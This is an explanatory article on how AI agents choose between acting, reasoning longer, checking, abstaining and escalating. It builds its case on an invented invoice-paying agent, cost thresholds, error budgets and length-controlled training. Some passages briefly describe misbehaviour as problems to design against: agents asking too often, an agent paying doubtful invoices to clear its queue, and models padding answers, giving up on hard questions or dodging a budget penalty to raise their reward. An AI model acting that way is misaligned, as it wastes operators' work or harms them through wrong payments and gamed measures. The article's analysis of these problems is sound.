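# How an AI agent should decide when to slow down, check its work or ask for help

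## The choices an agent has before it acts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, carries out a task by choosing its own steps and using other software to perform them. Companies use agents for work such as writing code and processing paperwork. An agent can mistakenly move money or delete files before anyone has read its output. It can make mistakes less likely by working longer on the problem, checking its result or asking someone, but these all take computing, time or a person's attention.

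The operator, the person or organisation that deploys an agent and sets its limits, decides how much caution a task deserves. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude models should behave, distinguishes operators, who build products and services on the models, from users, who talk to the models through them, though one person can be both.

### How an agent works

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, which software converts into numbers. In an example from Willison's *How coding agents work*, the phrase "the cat sat on the" becomes six tokens. The model predicts the next token from the ones so far, adds it to the sequence and predicts again. Providers charge for each token the model reads or writes, so tokens are a convenient measure of what an agent's work costs.

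On its own, a model only produces text. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in a program called a harness, which holds the instructions and gives the model a set of tools. A tool is a program the model can call, for instance to search a database or send a payment. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request, the instructions and the list of tools into one text and sends it to the model. The model then either writes a message to the user or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user, which may be a report that the work is finished or a question.

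Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and submits the expense claim. The company's system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap or what other rules might apply, so it may stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy before it tries again.

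Each step of a long job costs more than the last, because the model keeps no memory between calls and the harness resends the whole history every time (providers reduce the cost by charging less for text they have recently processed). Mistakes also build up. If the agent misreads an amount in its second step, the wrong amount goes into every later one, which is why Anthropic's *Building effective agents* warns of compounding errors and advises developers to have agents check their progress against real results, such as a tool's output, at each step.

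Most current models also write reasoning text, working through a problem before they answer or call a tool. Reasoning, repeated attempts and tool calls make up most of an agent's test-time compute, which is the computation a model uses while answering rather than during training. An effort setting guides how much test-time compute the model uses. It may be a level such as "medium", a number or a token budget. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the level governs reasoning, tool calls and the text the user sees, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. The form of the setting varies even among one company's models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 take an effort level and return an error if a developer sets a token budget for thinking, according to Anthropic's help pages.

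### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company has an agent that handles 1,000 supplier invoices a day. The company and its figures are invented. For each invoice, the agent reads the document, compares it with the company's records and decides what to do. A correct payment is worth $6 to the company. A wrong payment, which may go to the wrong account, be for the wrong amount or settle a bill that was already paid, costs $94, more than the company gains from fifteen correct ones. An unpaid invoice counts as zero. Asking an accounts clerk a question costs $4, whatever the answer.

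A commit action is one that changes something outside the agent, such as making a payment or deleting a file. Looking up an old order is not a commit action, because it changes nothing. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) divides commit actions into those the agent can undo and those it cannot, and also covers two kinds of step that change nothing, asking the user and searching for information. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, calls for extra care with tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. Before the payment, a mistake by the invoice agent has wasted only some tokens and a little time, but once the payment is made, the mistake has cost the company $94.

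### Five things it can do

The agent can act, which in this case means paying the invoice based on the information it already has. This takes no extra work, but it doesn't prevent any errors. Acting is enough for a simple invoice that matches its order.

An agent can think longer before it acts. This takes more tokens and time, but it helps guard against faulty reasoning, such as an error in a total that runs over forty lines and two currencies, or a discount clause read too quickly. Extra thinking draws only on what the model has in its context or learned in training, so it cannot supply a fact that only the user has, such as a price agreed by telephone. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) calls a question that lacks a necessary fact ill-posed. Long reasoning about such a question can at best establish that the fact is missing, and it may instead end in a plausible guess.

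Once thinking has produced a result, the agent can check it before using it, by redoing a sum with a calculator, searching the list of past payments or having a second model read the work. This catches slips and false beliefs about the state of the world. Checks use computing power, and they make mistakes of their own. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, count both the bad results that a check accepts and the good results that it rejects. A check's false-pass rate is the share of wrong results that it accepts. If ten invoices are wrong and the check accepts two of them, the rate is 20%. In the invoice office, a false rejection does less damage, because it leaves a good invoice unpaid or sends it to the clerk, but a check that rejects too many good invoices uses up the savings the agent was meant to bring.

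The agent can abstain, which means withholding the answer or action and saying so. Saying so matters because an invoice that the agent silently skips looks the same as one it has dealt with. Abstaining protects against a wrong payment from any cause, including causes the agent cannot identify. It costs whatever the task was worth, which is $6 for every invoice the agent would have paid correctly. *AgentAbstain* (2026) sorts the reasons for abstaining into those present before the agent starts and those that arise while it is working.

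Finally, it can escalate, which means handing a decision to a person or a stronger model. A person can supply preferences, permission and facts that appear in no record, such as what the user agreed to on the phone. Asking a person is therefore the natural way to avoid misunderstanding what somebody wants, but it does little to fix an error in the work itself. A user who has asked for a proof can tell the agent which theorem to prove, but that answer won't repair a step that doesn't follow from the one before. A stronger model might well fix the proof, at a higher price per token, but it has no more access to unrecorded facts about the user than the first model did.

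So an agent has to match the remedy to the error. OpenAI's *Model Spec* similarly separates misunderstanding a task from making a mistake while carrying it out. An assistant that deletes all the files when asked to "clean up my desktop" has misunderstood the task, and the suggested remedies include asking clarifying questions. An assistant that understands the task but gets a medication dose wrong has made an execution error. For errors of this kind, the *Model Spec* recommends avoiding errors of fact and reasoning, limiting side effects and expressing uncertainty.

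Missing information can be divided in much the same way. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a traveller who wants to change to a "later" flight. Only the traveller can explain what "later" means, but the agent can find the ticket number in the airline's system, so asking for it gives the traveller unnecessary work.

An agent does not need to resolve every doubt before it acts. *Ask, Relax, or Act* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for ambiguous requests. If one action is acceptable under every meaning, the agent should take it. If each meaning is feasible but no action suits them all, it should ask. If the request is impossible as it stands, it should propose the smallest permitted change. By this test, an invoice agent that cannot tell which of two departments ordered the printer paper should pay, provided the amount and the account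 are the same either way.

### Confidence and the operator's limits

To choose among the five, the agent needs to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Confidence is an estimate of the probability that a particular answer or action is correct. An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches its results, so that about 90% of the payments it gives 90% confidence are right. A calibrated agent's confidence can still be of little use. If it gives every payment 90% confidence and is right nine times in ten, it is perfectly calibrated, but the operator can't use its confidence to find the payments it got wrong.

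The threshold is the confidence above which the agent acts on its own. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a simple version, in which the experimenters told a model to choose an answer, rate its confidence in it, give the answer if the rating was above a stated threshold, and otherwise abstain.

Two figures, coverage and risk, describe the effect of a threshold. Coverage is the share of tasks the agent completes without abstaining or escalating, and risk is the error rate among those tasks. If the invoice agent pays 800 of its 1,000 invoices unaided and gets 8 of them wrong, its coverage is 80% and its risk is 1%. Raising the threshold tends to lower both, as long as the agent's confidence is at least somewhat related to whether it is correct. Either figure means little without the other, since an agent that pays only one easy invoice out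 of 1,000 can have a risk of zero.

An operator can govern these choices with a reliability budget, which sets limits on errors, computing and requests for help, and lists the actions that always need a check or approval. For example, a company might require a clerk to approve any payment to a new bank account, however confident the agent is.

A well-calibrated agent may still not keep to the budget. An agent complies when its behaviour changes with the operator's setting as the setting prescribes. A compliant agent pays fewer invoices unaided when the operator raises the threshold, and uses fewer tokens when the operator lowers the effort setting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows from psychology a distinction between monitoring, in which a system assesses its own work, and control, in which it uses the assessment. It cautions that a model may have information about the quality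 of its answer without reliably acting on it.

### What a fixed habit costs

It would be simpler to give the agent one habit and leave it at that. Three invoices are enough to show the trouble.

The first is the monthly bill from the cleaning company. The amount, the order and the bank account all match, and the bill is correct. The second is from a parts supplier that has sent the same bill again under a new number. The original, paid last week, is in the list of past payments. The third is from a consultant. Its total matches the order, but a note at the bottom reads "less the discount we discussed". The clerk who took the call about the discount remembers it, but nobody wrote it down.

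The table gives the result of each habit in dollars, assuming the clerk always answers correctly. It leaves out the cost of computing.

| Habit | Cleaning bill | Repeated bill | Consultant's bill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop: always end in a payment | +6 | −94 | −94 | −182 |
| Always check the records, and pay if they match | +6 | 0 | −94 | −88 |
| Always ask the clerk | +2 | −4 | +2 | 0 |
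| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay the first, check the second, ask about the third | +6 | 0 | +2 | +8 |

The agent that never stops pays the repeated bill, then guesses at the discount or ignores it. The agent that always checks handles the repeated bill well because the answer is in the records. On the consultant's bill, its check passes but the payment is still wrong, and repeating the check wouldn't help. The agent that always asks avoids both losses, but on these three invoices it earns the company only as much as an agent that does nothing.

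These invoices are harder than a typical batch. On an ordinary day, most would presumably look like the cleaning bill, which would favour the bolder habits and make constant asking look worse. On 1,000 invoices that were all in order, paying at once would bring in $6,000, while asking first would bring in $2,000. At a minute a question, the clerk would need almost seventeen hours to get through them. Anthropic also considers asking too often a fault in its models, and its constitution lists checking in more than necessary on simple agentic tasks as overcautious behaviour.

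The approach in the last row of the table does better than the others because the choice changes with the invoice. An operator can work out beforehand, from the prices and the chance of error, which choice is best for each kind of case. But this approach works only if the agent can tell the three invoices apart before it pays, and the consultant's bill differs from a routine one by a single line at the bottom of the page.

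## Turning the costs of error into a written budget

### The rule for acting

Whether the agent should pay an invoice depends on how likely the payment is to be right and on what a right and a wrong payment are worth. Call the agent's confidence p, the value of a correct payment V and the cost of a wrong one L. Paying gains V with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worth pV − (1 − p)L. Leaving the invoice unpaid is worth zero. Paying is therefore the better choice when

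pV > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to p > L / (V + L).

In the invoice office, V is $6 and L is $94, so the threshold is 94/100, or 0.94. If the agent pays 100 invoices at that confidence, the 94 correct payments bring in $564 and the six wrong ones lose $564. At a confidence of 0.90, the 90 correct payments bring in $540 and the ten wrong ones lose $940.

The rule comes from research on pattern recognition, in which a machine sorts inputs, such as printed characters, into classes. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best policy for a machine that may also reject an input, or decline to classify it. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, summarized the policy as rejecting the input if the probability of its most likely class is below a threshold that depends on the relative costs of an error and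 a rejection. This version counts only costs, but it gives the same answer. Compared with a correct payment, leaving an invoice unpaid costs the company $6 and a wrong payment costs it $100, so the agent should abstain when the chance of error is above 6/100.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two prices, so it would still be 0.94 if both were ten times as large. But an error in the ratio can change the threshold considerably. It would be 0.98 if a wrong payment actually cost $294, and 0.70 if the company usually got its money back and lost only $14 on average.

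The rule also relies on the agent's confidence being accurate. An agent that reports 0.96 when it is right nine times in ten will lose an average of $4 on each of those payments. If it is overconfident about only one kind of invoice, such as those in foreign currencies, a separate threshold for that kind will work better than a higher threshold for all invoices.

### How a clerk changes the threshold

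Suppose the agent can also ask a clerk who is always right. A question costs $4 and leads to a correct payment worth $6, so asking is worth $2. Paying without asking must now have an expected value above $2 instead of above zero, which requires a confidence above 0.96. Equivalently, the agent should act alone only if its chance of error is below the cost of a question divided by V + L, here 4/100. Cheaper questions raise the confidence threshold, which would be 0.99 at $1 a question.

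The table shows the average value of each choice in dollars.

| Confidence | Pay | Ask | Abstain | Best choice | Best choice with no clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | +5 | +2 | 0 | Pay | Pay |
| 0.95 | +1 | +2 | 0 | Ask | Pay |
| 0.90 | −4 | +2 | 0 | Ask | Abstain |
| 0.70 | −24 | +2 | 0 | Ask | Abstain |

A clerk who sometimes makes mistakes is worth less than this, and the threshold for paying unaided then falls back towards 0.94.

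The $2 also depends on there being a correct payment for the clerk to find. If the company has already paid the bill, the clerk can only tell the agent not to pay, and the company loses $4. If repeated bills were the only danger, asking would be worth 6p − 4, which is negative when p is below two-thirds. The agent would then pay when p is above about 0.96, ask when it is between 0.67 and 0.96, and leave the invoice unpaid when it is below 0.67.

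In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz derives a pair of thresholds like this for LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Below the lower threshold it did nothing, between the two it asked, and above the upper one it opened the calendar and filled in what it could. Horvitz calculated the thresholds from the value of acting, asking or doing nothing, both when the user wanted help and when the user did not. The thresholds could change with the circumstances. The one for acting should rise when the user is absorbed in other work, because an unwanted calendar window is then more of a nuisance. Users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly.

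The rest of the invoice example uses the simpler assumption, that asking is always worth $2.

### When more thought is worth its price

So far the agent's confidence has been fixed, but the agent can often change it by thinking longer or running a check. In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) define the expected value of computation as the improvement a computation should bring to the decision, minus the loss from running it. The agent should stop and act when no further computation has a positive expected value. They credit the approach to I. J. Good, who had proposed it for game-playing programs two decades earlier.

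Suppose the agent's confidence in an invoice is 0.95. If it stops now, it will ask the clerk, which is worth $2. Suppose another round of reasoning would leave its confidence at 0.99 half the time and at 0.91 the other half. (For a calibrated agent the two must average 0.95, because an agent that expected its confidence to rise should have raised it already.) At 0.99 it would pay the invoice, which is worth $5, and at 0.91 it would still ask. The average is $3.50, which is $1.50 more than asking now, so the extra reasoning is worth doing if it costs less than $1.50.

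For an invoice at 0.98, the same effort would end at either 0.97 or 0.99, and the agent would pay in both cases. The average value is $4, the same as paying at once, so any money spent on the reasoning is lost.

Horvitz and colleagues also put a ceiling on the value of thinking, which is what the finished computation would be worth if it were instant and free. For an invoice, the best a check could do is establish for certain whether the payment is right. For invoices at 0.95, an agent that knew this would pay 95% of the time and ask the other 5%, for an average of $5.80. That is $3.80 more than the $2 it expects without a check, so no check of such an invoice can be worth more than $3.80, and a check that makes mistakes is worth less. For an invoice at 0.999, the ceiling is about ten cents. A database search may well cost less than that, so it can make sense to run one even on routine bills,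 while a long second review of them would waste money.

In the 1989 paper's medical example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a computer has to recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. An unnecessary ventilator may mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of diseases such as pneumonia. If her breathing is failing, delay risks cardiac arrest. The computer calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability of respiratory failure and gradually narrows the gap between them, which halved about every 36 seconds on the hardware of the time. In sample cases, the estimate could cross the threshold for treatment well before the calculation was complete.

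Russell and Wefald developed similar ideas in their book *Do the Right Thing*. Liu's *Rational Metareasoning* (1999), which summarizes one of the book's chapters, lists two situations in which computing is pointless: when the likely gain is worth less than the time it takes, and when the result cannot make a difference. Adding up the consultant's bill again would be pointless for the second reason. *Knowing When to Quit*, by Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), applies the comparison within a single stretch of reasoning. The model stops as soon as its chance of ending with a correct answer falls below the value the operator assigns to abstaining.

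Estimating the value of a computation also takes computing, so Horvitz and colleagues suggest doing much of this analysis in advance. The invoice company could go through a month of records, count how often an extra check changed the decision for each kind of invoice, and use those counts to set a fixed limit. The agent can then keep to that limit through an effort setting or a token budget.

### A threshold for each payment or a limit on the average

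An operator may prefer to limit the agent's overall error rate instead of setting a threshold for each payment. The two approaches can lead to very different behaviour.

Suppose the company's 1,000 invoices on a typical day fall into four groups, and the agent's confidence is calibrated.

| Confidence | Invoices | Wrong payments if the agent pays them all | Average value of paying one |
|---|---|---|---|
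| 0.99 | 700 | 7 | +$5 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 3 | +$1 |
| 0.90 | 140 | 14 | −$4 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 30 | −$24 |

An agent that pays only when the probability of being right is above 0.96 makes the first 700 payments. Each has less than a 4% chance of being wrong, and the average is 1%. The payments are worth $3,500.

Now suppose the operator's only instruction is to pay as many invoices as possible while keeping the average error rate within 4%. The agent can pay the first three groups, 900 invoices with 24 errors, at an error rate of only 2.7%. Because these easy invoices keep the average low, it can also pay 46 invoices from the last group, each of which has a 30% chance of being wrong. The agent has kept to its limit, but the day's payments are now worth only $1,896.

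*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves the general result for three instructions: minimise total loss when each rejection adds a fixed loss, accept as many cases as possible within a limit on average risk, and minimise average risk while accepting at least a given share of cases. For all three, the best policy accepts every case whose own risk is below some threshold and rejects every case above it, though it may have to choose at random among cases exactly at the threshold, as with the 46 invoices out of 100. The threshold depends on the instruction. Under a limit on average risk, it is never stricter than the limit and is usually looser. That threshold also depends on how risk is spread over the cases, so the same 4% limit would permit different payments on a day with fewer easy bills.

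A limit on the average is still useful. Franc and colleagues point out that it can be hard to weigh rejections against errors when their harms are measured in different units. A hospital might struggle to decide how many hours of a doctor's time equal one missed diagnosis, and find it easier to agree on a maximum rate of missed diagnoses. An average can also help reveal a badly calibrated agent. If the invoice agent pays only when its confidence is above 0.96, and 5% of its payments turn out wrong over a long period, its confidence must be too high.

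### Error budgets in site reliability engineering

Site reliability engineers, who run large online services, have used written limits on failure for years. They think a service should fail occasionally, because the last fraction of a percent of reliability costs more than it is worth. Google's *Embracing Risk* gives the example of a service with $1 million in revenue that could raise its availability from 99.9% to 99.99%. The improvement is worth $900, so the company should make it only if it costs less than that.

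The target is called a service level objective, and the error budget is the amount of failure it allows. A service with a 99.9% target may be down for 0.1% of the 43,200 minutes in thirty days, or 43.2 minutes, which matches the monthly figure in Google's *Availability Table*. The budget can also count failed requests instead of minutes. In *Example Error Budget Policy*, Thurgood (2018) describes a service with the same 99.9% target that receives a million requests in four weeks and may therefore fail 1,000 of them.

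Google introduced these budgets to settle an argument between product developers, who did well by releasing new code quickly, and reliability engineers, who did well by preventing failures, many of which new code caused. In *Embracing Risk*, product managers set the objective, a monitoring system measures the failures, and developers may release new code as long as some of the budget remains. In Thurgood's sample policy, if a service's failures over the past four weeks exceed its budget, its team halts all changes except the most urgent repairs and security fixes. A single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget requires a written investigation, and the chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation.

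The invoice company can copy much of this, including the measurement, the response agreed in advance and the named person who settles disputes. It should be more careful about using up whatever budget is left. A development team with most of its budget remaining can reasonably take more risks, because it gets faster releases in return. But an invoice agent that has had a good month gains nothing by starting to pay at 0.90, because each of those payments loses an average of $4.

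An error budget also works badly when failures differ greatly in the harm they do. Google compares two faults in a contacts app: some profile pictures fail to load, or the app shows one user's private contacts to somebody else. Google would not treat the leak as a few failed requests among millions, and considers it appropriate to take the whole service down during the investigation. The equivalent in the invoice office is a short list of commit actions that need approval however confident the agent is.

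### A sample budget

A reliability budget for the invoice agent could fit on one page.

| Subject | Limit or instruction |
|---|---|
| Prices | Correct payment, $6. Wrong payment, −$94. Unpaid invoice, $0. Question to the clerk, $4. |
| Threshold | Pay unaided above 0.96, or above 0.94 when no question is available. |
| Maximum risk | 2% of unaided payments over 20 working days. |
| Computing | 20,000 tokens and two minutes for each invoice. |
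| Questions | 100 a day. |
| Check before every payment | Search past payments for the same supplier and amount. |
| Clerk's approval, always | Any payment to a new or changed bank account, any payment over $10,000, and any change to a supplier's record. Approvals do not count as questions. |
| Audit | Each day the clerk examines 20 unaided payments, chosen at random. |
| If limits conflict | Keep to the approvals, checks and thresholds. Leave the remaining invoices unpaid and report them. |
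| If risk is too high | At 1.5%, warn the head of accounts. Above 2%, stop unaided payments until the head of accounts decides what to do. |
| Owner | The head of accounts, who reviews the budget every three months. |

The token limit is based on comparing the price of computation with its value. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, 20,000 tokens cost ten cents, far less than the $1.50 that another round of reasoning was worth on the 0.95 invoice. A company with more expensive computing or easier invoices would choose a lower limit. A hundred questions, at a minute each, take the clerk an hour and forty minutes.

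The maximum risk is lower than the 4% that the threshold of 0.96 would guarantee, because the company expects the agent to do better. On the typical day above, the agent would pay the 700 invoices at 0.99 and perhaps the 60 at 0.95, and get about 10 of the 760 (1.3%) wrong. An error rate above 2% suggests that the agent has become overconfident or that the invoices have changed.

The company can find this out only if somebody keeps checking. Samani and Atkeson warn that a system which stops checking a model's output once it has proved reliable will not detect a later decline, and they recommend checking a random sample. Checking twenty payments a day would give a sample of 400 over the period, in which the company would expect about five errors. More than eight would exceed the 2% limit, but with a sample this small, that would happen by chance in roughly one period in twelve even if the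 error rate had not changed. A false alarm is expensive, since during a stop the agent would earn the company only $200 a day from its hundred questions, so it makes sense for a person to look at the errors quickly before deciding how long the stop should last. Google also mentions gentler responses than a complete halt, such as slowing releases when the budget is nearly gone.

The approval list covers cases where the $94 average is a poor guide. A fraudster who persuades the company to change a supplier's bank details may take tens of thousands of dollars, and the agent may be highly confident throughout. The harness should refuse to run the payment tool without the required approval. Samani and Atkeson argue for this kind of mechanism in general, which blocks a forbidden action whatever the model produces.

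### When the agent cannot meet every limit

On a typical day, 300 of the 1,000 invoices fall below 0.96, but the agent may ask only 100 questions. The other 200 invoices have to be handled another way.

The agent should use its questions where they add most. A question about an invoice at 0.95 adds only $1, because paying without asking is already worth $1. A question about one at 0.90 or 0.70 adds $2, because the agent would otherwise leave it unpaid. The agent should spend all 100 questions on the 240 less certain invoices. The day's total is the same whichever of them it picks, so suppose it asks about the 100 at 0.70. It can then pay the 60 invoices at 0.95 under the lower threshold and leave the 140 at 0.90 unpaid. The day is worth $3,760, compared with $4,100 if questions were unlimited. To do this, the agent has to sort the day's invoices before it asks about any of them. If it asked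 about each doubtful invoice as it arrived, it would use some of its questions on invoices it could have paid without asking.

An agent under pressure to finish might pay the 140 invoices as well. That would clear the queue and raise coverage from 76% to 90%, but the company would lose $560. The risk would be 2.7%, which is over this budget's limit but would be within a limit of 4%. So the budget has to state which limit takes priority, and the sample budget puts risk ahead of coverage. If the agent reaches its token limit without a clear result, it should likewise treat the invoice as below the threshold, since running out of tokens is no evidence that the payment is correct.

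The agent should then tell the operator how many invoices it paid, asked about and left unpaid, and list the unpaid ones with the reason for each. It should also name the limit that caused the problem and estimate the value of changing it. Here, 140 more questions would bring in $280 after the cost of the clerk's time. The head of accounts can use that estimate to decide whether to raise the limit, hire help or accept the delay.

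A warning is more useful before the limit is reached. In a set of worked scenarios from Google Cloud, reliability engineers first get automated alerts that a failing service's objective is at risk. They call in the developers if they need help, and block releases if the 30-day budget runs out and nobody has found the cause. Once the invoice agent has sorted the morning's invoices, it could likewise tell the clerk that 300 are doubtful and that it can ask only 100 questions, while the clerk may still have time to rearrange the day.

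### Costs that fall on other people

The $94 covers only the company's own losses. If a payment goes to the wrong account, the supplier who should have received it may have to borrow to pay its staff. Suppose a wrong payment costs the supplier $100 on average. Including this raises the total cost to $194. The threshold then rises from 0.94 to 0.97, or from 0.96 to 0.98 when a clerk is available. If the company leaves the supplier's cost out, its agent will make payments when it is less sure they are correct, and suppliers will bear part of the cost of the extra errors.

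The operator sees the errors and handles the complaints, so it is well placed to estimate the figure, but it also gains by setting the figure low. At Google, product managers usually set the tolerance for failure, and they too work for the company that saves money when the target is loose. A contract can partly correct this incentive. Google describes a contract for its paid office software that promises business customers a certain availability, with penalties if the service falls short, and a stricter target that it sets internally. The penalties make Google bear part of its customers' loss. Interest on late payments could likewise make the company bear part of its suppliers' loss, and the company could then add that interest to L like any other expense.

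Some people have no contract to protect them, such as a stranger who receives the money by mistake and has to explain it to a bank. It seems best for the operator to estimate their losses in writing and get approval from someone who is not rewarded for the number of invoices the agent pays. The agent should not choose the figure, since it would then be setting its own threshold.

Operators who would rather not put a price on harm to others may prefer to choose a threshold directly. Horvitz observes that such a threshold still implies a set of values. Anyone who knows that a question costs $4 and that the agent pays without asking when its probability of being correct is above 0.96 can work out that the company treats a wrong payment as $100 worse than a correct one. A supplier who knows that the company itself would lose the full $100 can also see that the company gives no weight to the supplier's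 losses.

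## Training a model to follow an effort setting

The sample budget allows the invoice agent 20,000 tokens for each invoice. The easiest way to set such a limit is to write it in the prompt. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested this by prompting two of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models to reason at a certain length on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Verma then measured the average number of tokens each model used.

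| Tokens requested | Used by Qwen3-8B | Used by Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 397 |
| 512 | 667 | 479 |
| 1,024 | 735 | 565 |

Requesting four times the length made Qwen3-8B write only 70% more. Both models wrote too much when the requested length was small and too little when it was large, and Verma concludes that the length depended mostly on the problem. To get closer control, developers include the setting in the model's training.

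### Rewarding the requested length

Most of the training methods use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and the training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, using extra tokens doesn't lower it. The methods differ in how they make the reward depend on length as well.

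Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a small model on 40,000 maths questions. They ended each question with an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens", choosing the number at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward was

(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × (difference between the tokens requested and the tokens used).

If the prompt requests 2,000 tokens, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 if it uses 2,000 tokens and 0.85 if it uses 1,500. A wrong answer of the right length gets 0. Correctness therefore matters more than length unless the answer is very far from the requested length, but a model that has solved the problem in 1,500 tokens can still get a higher reward by adding 500 tokens of padding.

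Padding wastes money if the operator only wants a ceiling. For that case, Aggarwal and Welleck trained a second version, L1-Max, with a reward given only for correct answers. A correct answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, a shorter one earns more and a longer one earns less. L1-Max was about as accurate as a version trained without length requests, and it sometimes used only half as many tokens as the version that aims for an exact length. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the developers of that Korean model trained it with the exact-length reward for about 300 steps and then with the ceiling reward for about 100 more, using limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

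### Markers inside the reasoning

A model given only a token budget at the top of the prompt has no running count of how much it has used. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides one by having the software insert control tokens into the reasoning as it grows. Eight control tokens mark eighths of the budget, so with a budget of 2,000 tokens a new one appears every 250. The same eight work for a budget of any size because they mark fractions of it.

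The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate 41,000 worked solutions that already contain the markers. Wen and colleagues set each solution's budget by rounding its length up to the next multiple of 50, so the examples nearly always finish just inside the limit. The second stage is reinforcement learning, with 70% of the reward for a correct answer, 15% for the right format and 15% for length. The length reward drops much more sharply for answers that exceed the budget than for answers that fall short of it. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, an answer of 1,500 tokens gets 94% of the length reward, while an answer of 2,500 tokens gets none.

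### A price for each token

L1 and BudgetThinker require someone to set a length before the work starts, but the right length depends on how hard the question is. A developer can instead build the expected value of computation into the reward by subtracting a small penalty for each token, and let the model find the length. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and each token subtracts 0.00001. Another 1,000 tokens then lower the reward by 0.01, so they are worth generating only if they raise the chance of success by more than one percentage point.

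The next table applies this price to two invented questions.

| Tokens | Easy question: chance of success | Easy question: average reward | Hard question: chance of success | Hard question: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97% | 0.96 | 20% | 0.19 |
| 4,000 | 98% | 0.94 | 60% | 0.56 |
| 7,000 | 98% | 0.91 | 66% | 0.59 |

The model's reward is highest when it uses 1,000 tokens on the easy question and 7,000 on the hard one, which gives an average success rate of 81.5%. With a fixed length of 4,000 tokens per question, it would use the same 8,000 in total but succeed 79% of the time. The extra 3,000 tokens on the easy question would raise its success rate by one percentage point, while using them on the hard question would raise that rate by six.

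Changing the penalty per token changes the effort. At a penalty of 0.00003, the best length for the hard question falls to 4,000 tokens, while the best length for the easy one stays at 1,000. Thinking Machines, an AI company, used this to train Inkling, an open model it released in 2026. It varied the effort level in the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, across training samples and adjusted the penalty per token to match. Inkling learned to connect the two, and developers can now set its effort to any number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The reasoning also became terser during training and lost some of its grammar, though it remained comprehensible. The token penalty was the only part of the reward that encouraged this.

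OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to use low, medium or high reasoning according to a keyword in the system message. Some models don't have a range of settings at launch. Kimi K3 initially ran at maximum effort by default, with low and high modes planned for later updates (Kimi, 2026).

### When the cheapest answer is to give up

If the penalty per token is too high, the model learns not to try hard questions. At 0.00025 per token, every length in the table gives a negative net reward on the hard question, so the model does best by not trying. Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *e1* to any fixed penalty or fixed limit in training. A limit can also be too tight early in training, when the model hasn't yet found any solution, and the model then has nothing to learn from.

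A penalty for exceeding a budget has a similar weakness. In *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026), one model controls how long another reasons. If this were the only penalty, the controller could avoid it by stopping work on unsolved questions. The training therefore also penalises wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused.

Other developers encourage savings only when the agent succeeds. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a length penalty that applies only to successful attempts longer than a reference length for the same prompt, so a failed attempt gains nothing by being short. In *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), an agent that searches for information earns more for leaving more of its budget unspent, but only if it answers correctly. This approach seems right for the invoice agent too, since a wrong payment would cost far more than the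 few cents it might save on tokens.

A shared token budget removes the need to set a penalty for length. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), the model works through several problems in order under one hard token limit and gets no credit for those it fails to finish. A long solution reduces the reward only if it leaves too few tokens to finish another problem. Similarly, a limit of 200,000 tokens for ten invoices would let the agent in the invoice office use 60,000 on a difficult one if the other nine were simple.

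### A limit relative to the model's own answers

Kleinman and colleagues instead set the limit separately for each question and keep updating it. They add an instruction such as "Let's spend 40% effort" to a maths question, sample 16 attempts and average the length of the correct ones. The limit is 2.5 times that average, multiplied by the effort percentage. If the correct attempts average 2,000 tokens, the limit is 1,000 at 20% effort, 2,000 at 40% and 5,000 at 100%. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and below the limit, and 0 otherwise. If all 16 attempts fail, there is no limit for that question, so the model can try something longer.

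Hard questions automatically get a higher token limit because their correct answers are longer. The limit also falls as the model improves. Once correct answers to a question at 40% effort average 1,200 tokens, that becomes the new limit, and longer answers that used to be rewarded no longer are.

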